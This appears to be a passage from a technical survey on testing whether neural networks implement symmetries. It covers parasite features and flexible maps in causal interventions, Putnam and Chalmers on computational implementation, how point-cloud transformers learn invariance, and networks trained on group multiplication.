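A patch can also link two unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose a hidden value n is positive when the model will use a singular verb and negative when it will use a plural one. A neuron s is 1 for masculine subjects and −1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing weights, so gender cannot affect the verb.

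Now describe the two values by s and n−s instead of s and n. For the base "the man", let s = 1 and n = 1, so n−s = 0. For the source "the woman", s = −1. Patching s while keeping n−s at 0 gives n = −1, and the verb becomes plural. The patch makes gender appear to control the verb, because it reads a difference in one direction and writes it into another. Written out, the new activations are

h_base + ⟨a, h_source − h_base⟩ b,

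where a is the direction that the patch reads and b the direction along which it changes the activations. An idle neuron that records whether an image is upside down could appear to control a classifier's label in the same way.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a feature whenever one direction separates two classes of input, another direction controls the output, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. The two directions need not be connected in the network's normal computation.

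They then looked for parasite features in trained models, using distributed alignment search with slightly more flexible maps than usual, each a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. In pythia-1b, a patch could make the subject's gender control the verb's number, although English has no such rule.

The other main test was addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the mechanism looked plausible. In 27+64, the last digits add up to 11, so one carries a 1. Patching "no carry" from 18+11 into this sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had not found a carry variable, but the more flexible maps found one that controlled the answer.

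Two checks suggest that this variable is a parasite feature:

- When the researchers removed the two-dimensional plane that the map used, accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The patch was sufficient to change the answer, but the model hardly needed the plane to add.
- The same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% success for each. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7.

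The first check leaves some doubt because the model might compensate for the missing plane. The second is more informative, because a method that also succeeds for false hypotheses provides little evidence for a true one. Rotations alone failed here, but restricting the maps to rotations is not a general safeguard. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions, and in GPT-2 Medium rotations linked gender to verb number about as well as the more flexible maps did. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

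A tester can check symmetry claims against false hypotheses in a similar way. Suppose a fitted map makes a network treat an upright image as if it were turned by 90 degrees. The tester can fit the same kind of map to a false rule, such as one that pairs each quarter turn of the image with the output for a randomly chosen orientation. If the false rule works as well on new images, the true rule succeeds because the map is flexible.

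## Can every network be said to implement every symmetry?

A flexible enough map can make a network pass a causal test for a false hypothesis, such as one in which a carry adds 7. If testers put no limits on their maps, almost any network passes the test for almost any symmetry of its inputs.

### When a hidden action exists

Suppose a group acts on a layer's inputs, and we accept any hidden action, however complicated. A layer f is then equivariant exactly when

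f(x) = f(y) implies f(gx) = f(gy)

for every g and all inputs x and y. In words, if the layer gives two inputs the same values, it must also do so after both undergo the same transformation. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose f is equivariant under an action ρ. If f(x) = f(y), then f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) = ρ(g)f(y) = f(gy).
2. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each value v that the layer produces, pick an input x with f(x) = v, and define ρ(g)v = f(gx). By the condition, every such x gives the same result.
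3. This ρ is an action, because ρ(e)f(x) = f(x) and ρ(g)ρ(h)f(x) = ρ(g)f(hx) = f(ghx) = ρ(gh)f(x).

A layer that gives different inputs different values meets the condition, since f(x) = f(y) only if x = y. Any action on the inputs then defines an action on the hidden values. Applying ρ(g) means finding the input that produced the values, transforming it by g, and running the layer again.

Bökman and Kahl's idle neuron, ReLU(x1), fails the condition for the swap because it gives (5, 2) and (5, 7) the same output but gives their swapped versions different outputs. If x2 has a weight of 0.001, the neuron computes ReLU(x1 + 0.001·x2), and every pair of digits has its own output. For example, (5, 2) produces 5.002 and (5, 7) produces 5.007. The swap exchanges the digit before the decimal point with the third digit after it, so 5.002 becomes 2.005. The neuron now meets the condition for the swap,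 but it also meets the condition for every other permutation of the 100 pairs, including one that exchanges (5, 2) with (0, 7) and leaves the other 98 unchanged.

Many real layers probably keep their inputs apart in this way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer, if we ignore rounding. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

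A test that leaves the hidden action free, like the one based on mutual information, can therefore rule out equivariance, but passing it provides little evidence for any particular symmetry. Layerwise equivariance also becomes trivial, because the carried-over actions make every layer equivariant if the network's outputs are invariant and its hidden layers never merge inputs. Even the causal test of sufficiency cannot fail with these actions, because it replaces h(x) with ρ(g)h(x), which is h(gx) by definition, so the remaining layers produce the output for gx.

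None of this affects claims about outputs, because such claims specify how the output must transform. If rotating an image changes a classifier's label, the classifier is not invariant to rotation, whatever its hidden layers do.

### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers faced the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. As Shagrir recounts, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and rules for moving between them. In 1992, Searle argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor.

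Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument with the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity constantly disturb it. We can therefore define A as any state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and B as any state it is in during the other three. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

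Chalmers replies that this reproduces only a single run. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to go from A to B under other circumstances and follow the automaton's rules for states that never came up. Searle's wall fails for the same reason. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker result that every open physical system reproduces the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period.

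The requirement to cover unrealised cases excludes the rock but not a carried-over action, because ρ(g)f(x) = f(gx) holds for every input, including untried ones. Chalmers found a similar gap himself. If a system records every input it receives, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state, which we can label with the state an automaton would have reached. If it also has a dial with enough settings to stand for the automaton's remaining states, it implements every automaton with the same outputs. For example, such a system that always outputs zero would count as checking whether a number is prime and then outputting zero regardless. A layer that never merges inputs also keeps a record of this kind, since each input produces a different activation.

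Chalmers therefore requires that the automaton's state consist of several parts, that each part correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and that the rules hold for every combination of the parts' states. A system could still meet these conditions trivially if each region stored the previous contents of all the regions. But with three regions, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so no realistic system could do this. Chalmers concedes that such a system remains logically possible, and suggests that a full definition might also require a uniform mechanism behind each rule.

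### A theorem about networks and algorithms

Size is less of an obstacle in the mathematics of neural networks, because a single real number can encode an unlimited amount of information. Causal abstraction requires interventions on an algorithm to match interventions on a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses the unlimited capacity of real numbers to prove that this holds for almost any algorithm and network if the maps between them are unrestricted.

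The theorem concerns interchange interventions in new coordinates. A map φ for each layer turns the activations into the new coordinates, and φ can be any one-to-one map with an inverse. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for some choice of activations, whether or not an input produces them.
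- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input, as the algorithm does.

If these hold, some set of maps makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention. The proof builds the maps layer by layer:

1. Only a countable number of activation patterns can arise at a layer, while the real numbers are uncountable. We can therefore choose coordinates so that each one, on its own, identifies the whole pattern. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any coordinate.
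2. In a run without patches, φ followed by its inverse restores the original activations, so the output stays correct.
3. A patch combines coordinates from different inputs. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so we are free to choose which activations it maps back to.
4. The mixture still contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. We map it back to activations that make the network give this answer. Uncountably many activations do so, because small changes to them don't alter the winning output, so no two mixtures need to share the same ones.

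Network A shows how this works, although it breaks the second assumption by merging inputs such as (5, 2) and (6, 3). The "choosing" algorithm, which subtracts in the order set by O (1 if x1 ≥ x2, otherwise 0), failed when we aligned O with A's two neurons. We now use the coordinates O and q = h1−h2 instead. The base (5, 2) has coordinates (1, 3), and the source (1, 4) has (0, −3). Patching O gives (0, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose to map it back to the hidden values (−3, 0). The last step adds them to get −3, which matches the algorithm's result. In general, we map (0, q) back to (−q, 0) if q is positive, (1, q) back to (0, q) if q is negative, and (0, 0) back to (1, −1). The choosing algorithm then passes for every base and source.

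But the −3 comes from the map. A's neurons are ReLUs and never output a negative number.

For symmetry, the theorem means that unrestricted causal tests can't distinguish between different ways of computing the same invariant output. Under these tests, a large invariant classifier would implement both an algorithm that estimates an object's orientation and then discards it and one that never represents orientation. A network with asymmetric outputs still can't implement an algorithm with symmetric outputs, because the two must agree on ordinary inputs.

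### Can such maps be found in practice?

The researchers compared orthogonal matrices with flexible nonlinear maps, which were neural networks that can run backwards. The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to evaluate a logical formula about three pairs of vectors, where P, Q and R each mean that the two vectors in one pair are equal. Two algorithms give the same answer for every input. One computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes Q and "P or R", then checks whether both are true.

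The researchers trained some networks to use one particular algorithm of the two by patching during training. With linear maps, each network matched almost all patches for the algorithm it was trained on. A network trained on the first algorithm also matched about 75% of patches for the second, and a network trained on the second matched about 65% for the first. With nonlinear maps, the match rates for the two algorithms were almost equal, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm a network had learned.

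Nonlinear maps also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. In one test, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as one about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned this task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy to untrained models of all four sizes tested. Since the untrained models performed at chance, the map itself must have learned much of the task.

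Even when a map exists in theory, it can be too intricate to learn, and some searches for one failed. One task was to decide, given four vectors, whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. For a candidate algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, every type of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The nonlinear map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but not to 1,280,000. The network's third layer makes the first vector hard to recover. In that layer, the closest two sampled inputs with the same pairs equal were only 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in which pairs were equal.

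### New inputs, noise and complexity

One remedy is to test a map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. When the researchers used different names for fitting and testing, they found no map that worked for an untrained Pythia model with 410 million weights. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the linear map scored fairly high.

Geiger and colleagues write in their paper on computational explanation that the maps were strikingly difficult to find, even with multi-layered reversible networks. This matches the results for the stored-vector algorithm and the unseen names, but in most of the other tests such networks produced nearly perfect maps.

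Testing on new inputs excludes maps that memorise, but not maps that perform the computation themselves. For example, the map that makes network A appear to implement the choosing algorithm works for all numbers. A carried-over action can also work on new inputs if the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the input.

Sensitivity to noise is another useful check. For the neuron with the weight of 0.001, the inputs (5, 2) and (5, 7) produce values 0.005 apart, but after the swap the values are 5 apart. The hidden action magnifies this difference a thousandfold, so a small rounding error would ruin it. We can exclude such actions by requiring

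‖f(gx) − f(gy)‖ ≤ L·‖f(x) − f(y)‖

for some moderate number L. The original condition covers only inputs whose values are exactly equal. This one also covers inputs that the layer nearly merges. Network A satisfies it for the swap with L = 1, because exchanging two values preserves distances.

A tester could also penalize a map for its complexity. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, notes that the integers 1, 2, 3, … can "implement" any computation if we pair each integer with a step, but that the pairing is then just a list of the steps. Similarly, specifying an arbitrary permutation of 100 inputs takes about 525 bits, and more inputs require more bits. Specifying the exchange of A's two neurons takes one bit and covers all pairs of numbers.

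However, nobody has found a principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this problem, and points out that researchers never settled the same question for probes. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one avoids the problem. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So only the linear maps' success was evidence about what the model had learned.

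### Judging a claim by what it explains

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They say a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are willing to permit any map. Even a contrived map lets a tester control the system in principle, because every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to some operation on the system with a predictable result. But they think some true claims of implementation explain little.

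They illustrate this with two circuits that take two pairs of objects and output true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The first circuit compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. The second compares only the objects in the first pair and computes the answer directly from all four objects. The second pair's result can still be reconstructed by checking whether the first pair's result agrees with the final answer. With this translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. But changing one pair's result in the second circuit requires replacing some of its functions, not just setting a value.

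The difference matters for predictions. If a child solves the task for shapes and faces by the first method, and can also tell up arrows from down arrows, we would expect the child to solve it for arrows. We would have no reason to expect this if the child used the second method. Geiger and colleagues argue that we usually want to do more than explain behaviour we have already observed. We also want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and this requires maps that fit how the system works. They cite Huang and others (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task.

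We can predict from A's mirrored neurons that the network is invariant on (12, 3), and that it will stay invariant after a change to the output weights only if those weights remain equal. We can't predict either from a carried-over action, because we define ρ(g)f(x) as f(gx) and so have to run the network on the transformed input to know what the action does.

One objection is that what counts as a good explanation depends on what someone wants to know, so two researchers could disagree about whether a network implements a symmetry. Geiger and colleagues accept that explanation depends on the researcher's interests, but not that implementation does, in their minimal sense of the term. Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement by stating which inputs, transformations and changes to the network their claim covers.

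### Which restrictions follow from the network?

A restriction to linear hidden actions excludes many contrived cases. For the neuron with the weight of 0.001, the swap turns 1 into 0.001 and 0.001 into 1, and no single factor does both. Linear maps also can't make the choosing algorithm pass in network A. With the base (5, 2), a linear patch from a source with hidden values (s1, s2) would produce the output

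3 + a(s1 − 3) + b·s2

for some fixed a and b. The sources (1, 4) and (1, 8), with hidden values (0, 3) and (0, 7), must both give −3, so b = 0 and a = 2. But the source (8, 1), with hidden values (7, 0), must leave the output at 3, which requires a = 0.

However, requiring the hidden action to be linear doesn't exclude untrained layers. If W is a random invertible matrix, applying g to the input x multiplies the weighted sums Wx by the matrix WgW⁻¹, because WgW⁻¹(Wx) = W(gx). The layer therefore has an exact linear hidden action for every group that acts on the inputs by matrices, including groups that scramble an image's pixels.

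Requiring the hidden action to be orthogonal is stricter, but whether an action is orthogonal depends on the coordinates, and the requirement excludes network B. Very wide untrained layers can also nearly meet this requirement. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected dot product of the activations for two images depends only on the images' lengths as vectors and the angle between them, even after a ReLU. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way preserves the lengths and the angle, so a very wide layer has a nearly orthogonal hidden action for every scrambling.

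Allowing only permutations of a layer's outputs rules out random layers, because transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the filters, and a random layer is very unlikely to contain the transformed filters. Activation functions also give a reason for this restriction, since ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling, and tanh allows only reordering and sign changes. But requiring permutations everywhere would be too strict, because values that bypass the activation function can mix, as they do in network B.

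The most principled restriction for linear actions therefore varies from place to place in the network. At each activation function, it permits only the actions that this function allows. Between activation functions it permits any matrices, provided that the weights W satisfy

Wρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g)W,

where ρ_in and ρ_out are the actions before and after the weighted sums. A random W can satisfy this equation on its own, but the resulting action WgW⁻¹ will almost never pass through the next ReLU. If the weights and activation functions meet these conditions throughout, the symmetry holds on every input, not just the tested ones.

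Even so, a layer can pass for uninteresting reasons. A layer that copies an image's pixels is equivariant to every rearrangement of them, so its equivariance to quarter turns doesn't show that the network treats rotation specially. Also testing a few arbitrary rearrangements would reveal this.

### Nonlinear actions that a linear test would miss

Some hidden actions are nonlinear without being contrived. If a neuron stores an angle as a number from 0 to 360, a 20-degree turn changes 100 to 120 but 350 to 10. No linear map does this, even with an added constant. If two neurons store the cosine and sine of the angle instead, the same turn is linear.

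A trained network can have a less obvious nonlinear action. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and others (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a direction in the activations encodes a symbol, and the size of its contribution encodes the symbol's position. In a simplified version, the symbol in position 1 adds its direction once and the symbol in position 2 adds its direction ten times, so the sequence (a, b) produces a + 10b. Exchanging the positions should give 10a + b.

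No linear map can do this for all sequences. The exchange leaves (a, a) unchanged, so a linear map would have to leave its output, 11a, unchanged, and therefore every symbol's direction. It would then also leave a + 10b unchanged, but the exchange requires 10a + b. A simple nonlinear rule does work. Along each symbol's direction, it swaps the coefficients 1 and 10 and leaves 0 and 11 unchanged. Someone who tested only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the layer has no hidden action for the exchange.

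It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation carries a causal variable. Such models represent weekdays and months as circles, which need several dimensions, but moving around a circle is a linear action. A tester who suspects a nonlinear action can write down the rule in advance, as for the exchanged symbols, and check it on new sequences. That rule has no free parameters, so it can't adapt to the data as a fitted nonlinear map can.

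## How do transformers trained on transformed data become invariant?

A claim about a learned symmetry is more specific if it names the steps in the network that produce the symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues do this for small transformers trained on point clouds. They propose separate mechanisms for rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and look for signs of each in trained networks.

### The network and the groups

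The transformer stores 64 numbers for each point and updates them in two blocks. If X is the table of these numbers, with one row per point, a block computes

Y = X + SA(LN(X)), then X′ = Y + MLP(LN(Y)).

SA is the attention step. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each point's numbers separately. MLP is a small ReLU network that processes each point on its own. The terms "X +" and "Y +" are residual (skip) connections. Finally, the network adds up the points and computes a score for each class.

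The researchers trained the networks only to classify objects, without directly penalising asymmetry, and used a limited number of transformed copies of each object (16 for most of the networks they analysed). One data set, ModelNet10, has ten kinds of object, with 1,024 points per object. The other, 3D Topology, has spheres, single and double tori, pairs of separate spheres and pairs of linked tori. Stretching or shearing these shapes doesn't change their class, so a network could be invariant to every group in the table and still classify them correctly. The degrees of freedom are the number of values needed to specify a transformation.

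| Transformations | Degrees of freedom | How well the transformer learned invariance |
|---|---|---|
| changes of scale | 1 | well, from few copies |
| shifts | 3 | well, from few copies |
| rotations, with or without reflections | 3 | well, but needed more copies on ModelNet10 |
| rotations and shifts | 6 | well on 3D Topology, less well on ModelNet10 |
| rotations, shifts and changes of scale | 7 | well on 3D Topology, less well on ModelNet10 |
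| linear maps that preserve volume | 8 | poorly |
| all invertible linear maps | 9 | poorly |
| invertible linear maps and shifts | 12 | poorly |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues conclude that transformers are suited to transformations that preserve angles, which are in the first five rows. These transformations have fewer degrees of freedom, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because on 3D Topology the transformer learned a group with seven degrees of freedom well and one with eight poorly.

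Invariance to rotations, shifts and changes of scale also largely carried over beyond the training range, though least reliably for shifts. This is good evidence that the networks approximately meet the behavioural criterion within the tested ranges.

### Rotations: stable attention

For each pair of points i and j, attention computes a score from their rows xᵢ and xⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀBxⱼ / √d,

where B is a matrix of learned weights and d is the length of a row. A softmax turns the scores for point i into attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. Point i then receives the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼW_V xⱼ, where W_V is another learned matrix, the *value weights*.

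Rotations and reflections preserve the inner product of any two points. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the scores are proportional to inner products, so rotating the object leaves the attention weights unchanged. For example, the inner products of the point (1, 0) with (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1) are 1, 0 and 3. A quarter turn moves the three points to (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (−1, 3), and the inner products are again 1, 0 and 3. Every polynomial function of the points that is invariant to rotations and reflections can be written using only their inner products.

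B doesn't have to be exactly a multiple of the identity. The softmax gives the same weights for the scores (1, 0, 3) and (6, 5, 8), because only the differences matter. The attention weights are therefore invariant to a rotation R exactly when

xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points i, j and k of the object. B can treat some directions differently, as long as this makes no difference for the objects in the data.

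Rotating test objects hardly changed the attention weights in networks trained on rotated copies. Training on more copies made the weights in both blocks even more stable.

This is only suggestive evidence for the mechanism. Attention weights that ignored the input would also be stable, and the reported error does not account for how much the weights differ between objects. Stable weights also don't make the output invariant, because a weighted average of rotated points is itself a rotated vector. Some later step has to turn these vectors into invariant class scores, and the proposed mechanism does not explain how. Santos-Escriche and colleagues do not compare the mechanism with any rival for rotations, and show results for retrained, reduced networks only for shifts and scale.

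### Shifts: subtracting a landmark

A shift adds the same vector t to every point. The researchers consider three ways in which a transformer could become invariant to shifts:

- It could give all points equal attention and subtract their average position.
- It could make each point attend to its neighbours, as a convolution does.
- It could choose one point as a landmark and subtract its position from all the others.

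Subtracting an average and subtracting a landmark work for the same reason. If a shift leaves the attention weights unchanged, then

(xᵢ + t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + t) = xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ,

because the weights for each point sum to 1. Suppose three points lie on a line at 2, 5 and 9, and the second is the landmark. Their relative positions are −3, 0 and 4. After a shift by 10, the points lie at 12, 15 and 19, and subtracting 15 gives the same relative positions. In the transformer, the residual connection supplies xᵢ and the attention output supplies the term to subtract.

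For each of three test objects and their shifted copies, attention concentrated on a single point, often the same one for all copies of an object. This counts against both equal attention and attention to neighbours. Across the test set, the attention output also had a negative cosine similarity with the values that the residual connection carries, as one would expect from subtraction.

The published attention maps cover only 8 of the 1,024 points, so they can't show whether an object has one landmark or several. The maps for the Tetris-like shapes cover all four points and show the same concentration. But attention often concentrates on a few items in other transformers too. *What are you sinking?* (2025) found that some tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, consistently receive a large share of attention whatever they mean. Comparing these networks with ones trained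 without shifts would show whether the landmark is related to shift invariance.

A negative cosine similarity also shows only the direction of the attention output, not whether it is large enough to cancel the shift. If attention subtracts 90% of the landmark's position, a tenth of the shift remains. Layer normalisation also limits the size of the inputs to attention, so the attention output can't grow indefinitely as the object moves further away. This subtraction therefore can't cancel arbitrarily large shifts, which may be why invariance to shifts extended least reliably beyond the training range.

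To test the role of the residual connection, the researchers trained reduced networks with only attention and layer normalisation in each block. With residual connections, these networks became invariant to shifts and classified the 3D Topology shapes well. Without residual connections, the networks could not do both. This supports the idea that the networks use subtraction, but it doesn't favour subtracting a landmark over subtracting an average, because both need the residual connection.

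### Scale: normalisation and a large attention output

Layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = w(x − μ)/σ + b,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a point's 64 numbers, and w and b are learned. Doubling x doubles both x − μ and σ, so the result stays the same. The numbers (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) look identical after this step.

But the residual connection carries the unnormalised values, which still depend on the object's size. Santos-Escriche and colleagues propose that the network makes the attention output so large that this dependence has little effect on the sum of the two. If the attention output has length 20 and the residual values have length 1, doubling the residual values changes the sum by only about 5%.

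In networks trained on rescaled copies, the attention output was larger than the residual values in the second block but not in the first. The attention weights were mostly stable under rescaling. A reduced network with only attention and layer normalisation, and no residual connections, also learned scale invariance while classifying the 3D Topology shapes.

In that reduced network, the only source of error was the constant that the network adds when it turns a point's three coordinates into 64 numbers. Removing the constant would make the invariance exact, but the network would lose information about the object's shape as well as its size. Layer normalisation treats each point separately, so two points in the same direction from the origin would become identical, however far apart they were.

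The residual connection therefore helps with shifts but hinders scale invariance. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that these competing demands are another reason combined groups are harder to learn. Using two or four attention heads improved the results only slightly, although adding heads should help if each could handle one kind of transformation. In the paper's example, one head was more invariant than the other to both shifts and rotations.

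### Retraining and intervention

The reduced networks show what a transformer can learn with or without residual connections, but not how the full networks do the task, because a network trained without a component may learn a different way to do it.

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, points out that deleting part of a trained network and training a new network without that part test different things, and measures how much the results can differ. The networks label every position in a sequence, such as a stretch of DNA, and some of their blocks combine information from distant positions. Deleting these blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy by 0.351, while training a new network without them reduced it by only 0.042. The new network got most of the missing information from its normalisation layers, which average over the whole sequence.

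Similarly, a language model that depends on layer normalisation can be retrained to work without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) found that replacing all of GPT-2's normalisation layers with linear steps at once ruined the model beyond repair. Replacing them one at a time, with further training in between, produced a model that predicted text almost as well as the original. However, three neurons that adjusted the original model's confidence in its predictions no longer had any effect in the retrained one.

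Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that to learn what a particular network uses, one should change only the component in question and keep everything else fixed. The replacement value also matters. On a task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, they compared setting a component to zero with setting it to the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, so most of the damage from zero came from the misleading value, not from the loss of information.

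Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave targeted interventions to later work, so the evidence for the causal criterion is only partial. Such interventions could test the mechanisms. If a network trained on shifted copies cancels shifts by subtracting a landmark, halving the attention output in its first block should leave about half of each shift, and the invariance error should grow with the size of the shift. In a network trained on rescaled copies, multiplying the residual values in the second block by ten should make the predictions depend on the object's size.

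### Symmetry on the data and symmetry everywhere

The researchers also trained transformers on a task where the output should rotate with the input, which was to predict the direction perpendicular to an object's surface at each point. If the attention weights are invariant, the attention output rotates correctly as long as the value weights commute with the rotation:

W_V Rx = RW_V x.

This holds for every vector x and every rotation and reflection R only if W_V is a multiple of the identity. For example, a matrix that doubles only the second coordinate fails. Rotating (1, 0) by 90 degrees and then applying the matrix gives (0, 2), but applying the matrix first gives (0, 1).

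The learned value weights were not a multiple of the identity. Yet when the researchers rotated test objects, the inner products between the vectors W_V xⱼ hardly changed, as would happen if these vectors rotated with the object. The MLP's outputs were less equivariant, but still much closer to equivariance than a random baseline.

These findings are compatible because the network applies W_V only to vectors that come from actual objects. Each point starts with three coordinates, so in the first block these vectors occupy only a small part of the 64-dimensional space. For example, a matrix that stretches only the vertical axis doesn't commute with every rotation of three-dimensional space. But it leaves points in the horizontal plane where they are, so for those points it commutes with every rotation within that plane.

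Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that the equivariance holds only approximately, on the data and its transformed versions. The value weights W_V alone don't establish this. When the symmetry acts differently on the hidden features before and after W_V, a layer can be exactly equivariant without W_V being a multiple of the identity. Repeating the measurement on point clouds very unlike the training objects would help distinguish the two possibilities.

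Other experiments show that invariance learned from transformed copies can depend heavily on how closely the inputs resemble the training data. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained fully connected networks on digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees. Networks with built-in invariance classified 94.6% of test digits correctly, and ordinary networks 94.0%. But the ordinary networks quickly became less invariant as the researchers gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) likewise reports that networks trained on transformed copies gave stable outputs across orientations for familiar data, but much less stable outputs for new kinds of data.

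Learned invariance may not extend from one class to another. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) trained networks on nine digits in eight orientations and on the tenth digit in every orientation except upright. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all did much worse on upright images of the tenth digit than on ordinary test images. Training for longer did not help, but using more closely spaced orientations did. This suggests that the networks recognised the missing view from nearby views of the same digit instead of applying what they had learned about rotation from the other digits.

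This doesn't contradict the results for point clouds, where every class appeared in transformed versions during training. The form of the input may also matter. Attention can compute inner products directly from a point cloud's coordinates, whereas rotating an image moves brightness values between pixels.

Moskalev and colleagues made the invariance more robust by penalizing outputs that differed across orientations. The networks then stayed invariant as the images changed from digits to clothing, but their accuracy on digits fell to 87.9%. They also became less sensitive to input changes of all kinds, which accounts for part of the gain in invariance.

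## Which account of the networks trained on group multiplication is right?

Between 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network, trained to multiply the elements of a group, and proposed three different mechanisms. Having rival proposals makes it easier to judge how strongly the evidence favours any one of them.

### The task and its symmetry

Each network receives two group elements, x and y, and has to output their product xy. Most experiments use S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, where xy means applying y and then x. S5 has 14,400 possible input pairs. The networks train on only some of these pairs, which they soon memorise. Much later, they suddenly get the other pairs right too, a pattern researchers call *grokking*.

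The network has one hidden layer and gives every possible answer z a score:

f(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z)·ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

The network predicts the answer with the highest score. Each hidden neuron i adds a number lᵢ(x) for the left input x to a number rᵢ(y) for the right input y, and its output weight for the answer z is uᵢ(z). The constant c(z) does not depend on the inputs. This design contains no information about how group elements multiply.

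Computing with a group means combining its elements by the group's own rule, which is different from being equivariant under it. In this task, a network with perfect accuracy is equivariant in both inputs, even if it merely stores all 14,400 answers. This is because replacing x by gx changes the product from xy to gxy, and replacing y by yh changes it to xyh.

A more informative claim concerns the scores of all 120 possible answers:

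f(z | gx, yh) = f(g⁻¹zh⁻¹ | x, y).

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, call this property *bi-equivariance*. It holds exactly when the score depends only on the combination w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity if z = xy. The table of scores for all inputs and answers has 120³ = 1,728,000 entries, but in a bi-equivariant network it contains at most 120 different values.

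### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that the network works with the matrices of an irrep ρ:

1. It turns x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. It scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which equals the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹).

The trace of an orthogonal matrix is largest for the identity matrix, so z = xy gets the highest score. A network can use several irreps and add up their scores.

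For example, S3 is the group of six permutations of three objects. Its two-dimensional irrep moves the corners of an equilateral triangle. A permutation's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1, so it is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a cycle of all three objects. If x swaps 1 and 2 and y swaps 2 and 3, then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. This cycle is the correct answer and scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and the identity and the other cycle score −1.

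Addition modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after division by n, is a special case. Its irreps turn the number x into a rotation by the angle 2πkx/n, for some frequency k. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, as on a clock: 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score of an answer z is

2 cos(2πk(x + y − z)/n).

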